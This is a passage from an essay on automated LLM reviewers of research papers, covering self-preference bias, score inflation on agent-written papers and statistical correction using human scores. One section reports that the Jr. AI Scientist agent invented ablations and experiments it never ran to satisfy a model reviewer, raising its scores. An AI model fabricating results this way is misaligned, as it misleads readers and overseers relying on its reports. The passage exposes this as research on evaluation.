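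In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 13,378 ICLR papers and their reviews. They wanted it to check a paper's novelty and the evidence for each criticism before giving a score. Human reviews rarely spell out those steps, so they used Qwen and Gemini models to write them. The table compares DeepReviewer with DeepSeek-R1, which used The AI Scientist's review prompt and had no special training.

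| Test | DeepReviewer | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human score, ICLR 2024 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| Average distance from the human score, ICLR 2025 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Rank correlation with human scores, ICLR 2024 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation with human scores, ICLR 2025 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Picked the better of two papers, ICLR 2024 | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Picked the better of two papers, ICLR 2025 | 64.0% | 62.9% |

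Training nearly halved the gap between the reviewer's scores and human scores but barely improved its ranking of the papers. DeepReviewer's accept-or-reject decisions were right for 69% of the ICLR 2025 papers, the same accuracy as rejecting every paper.

Qwen and Gemini wrote part of DeepReviewer's training text, so DeepReviewer may have picked up some of their preferences along with the human scores. Gemini also judged the finished reviews. On the ICLR 2024 papers, it preferred DeepReviewer's reviews to those of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models 80% to 96% of the time, but to its own only 59% of the time. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign of objectivity, since Gemini still favoured DeepReviewer. Self-preference could also explain why DeepReviewer's lead over Gemini was so much smaller. However, reviews that Gemini wrote with a different prompt lost 97% of the time, so the evidence is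 mixed, and separating the explanations would take a second judge.

### What a test on human-written papers can't show

All of these tests used papers that people had submitted to conferences. Such papers can reveal whether a reviewer is lenient and how well it ranks human work. They can't reveal a preference for papers by research agents, because the tests contain none. (Some submissions probably include model-written passages, but the tests don't separate them.)

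A reviewer that gave every human-written paper the score people would give it, but scored every agent's paper 1.5 points higher than people would, would get a perfect result on every test above, because those tests use only human-written papers. Training on reviews of human-written papers has the same gap, since it doesn't teach a model how people would score an agent's paper. Yamada and colleagues' validation of o4-mini also has this gap, because it used only conference submissions.

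In their developers' own tests, CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer each gave scores that differed from human scores by about 0.9 points. Weng and colleagues used CycleReviewer to score papers by The AI Scientist and by their own research agent, CycleResearcher. They also had three experts review ten papers from each system. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues later ran DeepReviewer on published papers from both systems.

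| Papers | Human experts | CycleReviewer | DeepReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| CycleResearcher, average paper | | 5.4 | |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 4.8 | 7.0 | |
| CycleResearcher, six published papers | | | 3.9 |

Two reviewers agree with people about equally well on human-written papers, but their scores differ by about a point on The AI Scientist's papers and by more on CycleResearcher's. These differences are approximate because the scores in each row may not come from exactly the same papers.

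The largest gap is 2.2 points, between CycleReviewer's and the experts' scores for CycleResearcher's best papers. Much of it must come from selection, since choosing the best of 100 papers raised CycleReviewer's average score from 5.4 to 7.0. But CycleReviewer scored even the average unselected paper higher than the experts scored the selected ones. Weng and colleagues had also trained the writer on CycleReviewer's ratings, which raised its average score by 0.24. This version of the writer and its reviewer were both Mistral models, so a family premium could also have contributed.

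None of these explanations applies to The AI Scientist. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 wrote its papers, and CycleReviewer was not used to train the writers or choose the papers. CycleReviewer was from a different model family than the writers and was trained on human reviews, but it still scored the papers 0.7 points higher than the experts did. Either it overrates these papers or the three experts were unusually strict.

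The human-scored papers used to check a reviewer have to include papers by the research agent it reviews. The agent's papers should be chosen at random, not for their quality, and the people scoring them shouldn't know who wrote them. Including some human-written papers would help hide authorship, and would also separate the reviewer's general leniency from its preference for model-written text. If the developer changes the agent or trains it on the reviewer's scores, the old sample no longer shows how far the reviewer's scores are from human scores.

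### High scores and invented experiments

Jr. AI Scientist, a research agent built by Miyai and colleagues, starts from a published paper and its code. It uses Claude to look for an improvement, runs experiments until the new method beats the original, and writes up the result. GPT-4o reviews the drafts and suggests changes. For the final scores, the team used DeepReviewer, which comes from a different model family than the writer.

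The agent produced six papers from each of three starting papers. A team member picked the best paper from each set of six, and DeepReviewer gave these three an average score of 5.75. Papers from five earlier systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.50. All 18 of the agent's papers averaged 5.30, so picking the best raised the average by 0.45 points. Human reviewers gave the ICLR submissions in DeepReviewer's test set an average of 5.33, so a score of 5.75 suggests that the agent writes better papers than the typical researcher submitting to a leading conference.

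The team then compared the chosen papers with the actual code and results. They found no invented references and no test data leaking into training, but they found irrelevant citations and claims that the figures didn't support. Some papers also described extra experiments that the agent had never run. For one of the starting papers, DeepReviewer had given other drafts 6.25 and 6.50, above the chosen draft's 6, even though those drafts contained more false numbers and claims.

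The review process encouraged some of this fabrication. When the GPT-4o reviewer criticized a draft for having too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the draft's review score rose. The team told the agent not to invent data and gave it a clear summary of the real results. The summary seemed particularly important, but neither measure stopped the problem completely.

For the outside assessment, the model reviewers at Agents4Science read earlier versions of the papers. They described the work as technically sound and clearly presented, but criticised its small improvements, modest novelty and lack of comparisons with other methods. The conference rejected the papers, though Miyai and colleagues point out that most of the accepted papers had human help.

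No human scored these papers, so it is impossible to calculate how inflated the 5.75 is. The team's inspection shows only that DeepReviewer's scores did not reflect serious faults. Human referees might also have missed these faults, since an invented ablation looks the same as a real one in a paper. People who provide reference scores for research agents' papers therefore need to see the code and results as well as the paper.

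### Whether training reduces self-preference

None of these studies tested whether training on human reviews makes a reviewer less biased towards its own model or family. CycleResearcher provides a small hint that it might. Weng and colleagues built three versions of the writer, and CycleReviewer gave an average of 5.38 to the one based on Qwen2.5 72B, 5.36 to the one based on Mistral Nemo, and 5.15 to the one based on Mistral Large 2, which is also CycleReviewer's base model. But with no other judge for comparison, CycleReviewer could still have inflated the scores of that last writer if its papers were weaker.

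OpenReviewer would suit a proper test of whether training reduces self-preference, because anyone can run Llama 3.1 8B with and without OpenReviewer's training. Both versions could score papers by Llama-based agents and by agents from other families, and the additive model would show whether the extra score for same-family papers shrank. Comparing both versions' scores with human scores of the same papers would show whether training also reduced a general preference for model-written text.

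### Correcting an average with 20 human scores

A developer can also leave the reviewer as it is and correct its average afterwards. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements, and its confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are biased. For paper scores, the basic version is

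corrected average = average automated score + average of (human score − automated score) in the sample

In a hypothetical example, an automated reviewer gives an agent's 200 papers an average score of 6.4. People score a random 20 of those papers and give them an average of 4.8, while the reviewer's average for the same 20 is 6.5. The reviewer therefore scores the sample 1.7 points too high, and the corrected average for all 200 papers is 6.4 − 1.7 = 4.7. The 1.7 points may include general leniency, a bias toward model-written text and a further bias toward text from the reviewer's own model, but the developer can correct for the total without separating them.

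With only 20 papers, the correction is imprecise. If the differences between human and automated scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.5/√20, or 0.34. The 95% interval would then be about 4.0 to 5.4, which is wide but well below 6.4.

The sample also has to be random. The human scores from Agents4Science cover only the papers that the models rated highest, so they can't be used to correct the models' average score for the whole conference.

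The automated scores may not add much to the human ones. The 20 human scores already give an unbiased average of 4.8. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the standard error of that average is 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the basic correction. In this example, using the human scores alone would be more precise than using the automated reviewer with the basic correction.

A more flexible version, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, avoids this by giving the automated scores a weight, λ:

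corrected average = λ × average automated score for the other papers + average of (human score − λ × automated score) in the sample

If λ is 1, the formula is almost the same as the basic correction, except that it averages the model's scores over only the 180 papers without human scores, which barely changes the result in the example. If λ is 0, only the human scores count. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the human scores alone. Developers should check which formula their software uses, because in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) λ multiplies the correction instead, so setting it to 0 leaves the model's scores uncorrected.

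With the best λ, the share of the variance that the automated scores remove is

r² × (papers without human scores / all papers)

where r is the correlation between human and automated scores. If DeepReviewer's 0.40 is typical, this is 0.16 × 0.9, or about 14%, and the 20 human-scored papers are worth about 23. With a correlation of 0.8 they would be worth about 47. Leniency doesn't appear in this formula, so a generous reviewer is as useful as a strict one if its scores rise and fall with the human ones. Training that fixes a reviewer's average without improving its ranking therefore gains nothing here.

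The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the reviewer gives one draft 7.0 because of its wording, and a better draft 6.8. Subtracting 1.7 from both gives 5.3 and 5.1, so the agent still keeps the worse draft.

Correcting each writer's average separately makes comparisons between writers fairer, but it takes many human scores. With 20 papers per writer and the same standard deviation of 1.5, the gap between two corrected averages has a standard error of 0.47, which is larger than the own-model premium of 0.3 in the earlier invented example. Reducing the standard error to 0.15, half of that premium, would take about 200 human-scored papers per writer.

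### Noisy human reviewers

Human scores may seem a poor standard, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed, and a person's review may not be better than a model's. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and model reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The scientists recorded whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and well supported.

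| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewers, but more of its criticisms met all three standards. Each model could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a handicap, but it may have helped the models by making them leave out their weaker criticisms.

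The scientists often disagreed with each other as well. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

These results are a good reason to use model reviewers for finding faults. They are weaker evidence for trusting the reviewers' scores, because a reviewer can list real faults and still rate the paper too highly. The study also used ordinary journal papers, so it can't show how the models would treat a research agent's work.

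The noise in human scores is also less harmful than a bias that all the models share. Suppose each human score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. If three people review each of 20 papers, the standard error of the average of all 60 scores is 1.5/√60, or about 0.19. Averaging wouldn't shrink a bias that all the automated reviewers share, as the earlier panel example showed. Human scores are therefore still useful as an anchor, although the noise means that more reviews are needed.

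This argument depends on people making different errors, and the study gives some support for that. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two human reviews of the same paper, 3.4% of the pairs made the same point. For two model reviews, the figure was 20.9%. Some of that difference comes from review length. By a rough calculation, each criticism in a human review has about 0.3 matches in another human review, while each criticism in a model review has about 0.9 matches in another model's review, which is still three times as many.

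The models also made some of the same mistakes. The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model had ignored the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that CERN normally keeps internal. Another 37 comments said that a model had described something as missing when it was in the paper.

Kim and colleagues also used human labels to get their overlap figures. Because there were 65,704 pairs of criticisms, they had GPT-5.4 decide which pairs matched and checked it against 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. With those error rates, a true overlap of 3.4% would be measured as 6.0%, and about half of the reported matches would be false. The team corrected the overall rate for these errors, but as with paper scores,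 the correction doesn't show which matches are wrong.

Human reviewers can share biases too, and collecting more reviews won't remove them. If most referees undervalue a certain kind of work, scores corrected using their reviews will undervalue it too.

### Leaving the decision to people

The OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer papers say their systems should assist human reviewers, not replace them. Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the criticisms that models and people raise. A single model covered 27% of the points in a human review, about as many as another person did (26%). Three models together covered only 46%, so authors who got three model reviews instead of three human ones would miss about half of the specific points that people raise.

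If a research agent writes 100 drafts, people could score a shortlist of five. Miyai and colleagues did something similar when one of them chose a draft that DeepReviewer hadn't ranked highest. If the automated reviewer makes the shortlist, adding a few random drafts would show what it tends to discard. People's scores for those random drafts could also serve as the sample for correcting the reviewer's average. People should score the drafts before they see the automated scores, as the experts at Agents4Science did.

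Model reviewers can do checks that people rarely have time for. In 28 comments, the scientists praised models for reading a paper's source code, and one reported not doing this regularly because it takes too long. Miyai and colleagues want reviewers that can read the code and result files as well as the paper, since those files would show whether an agent had run the experiments it describes.
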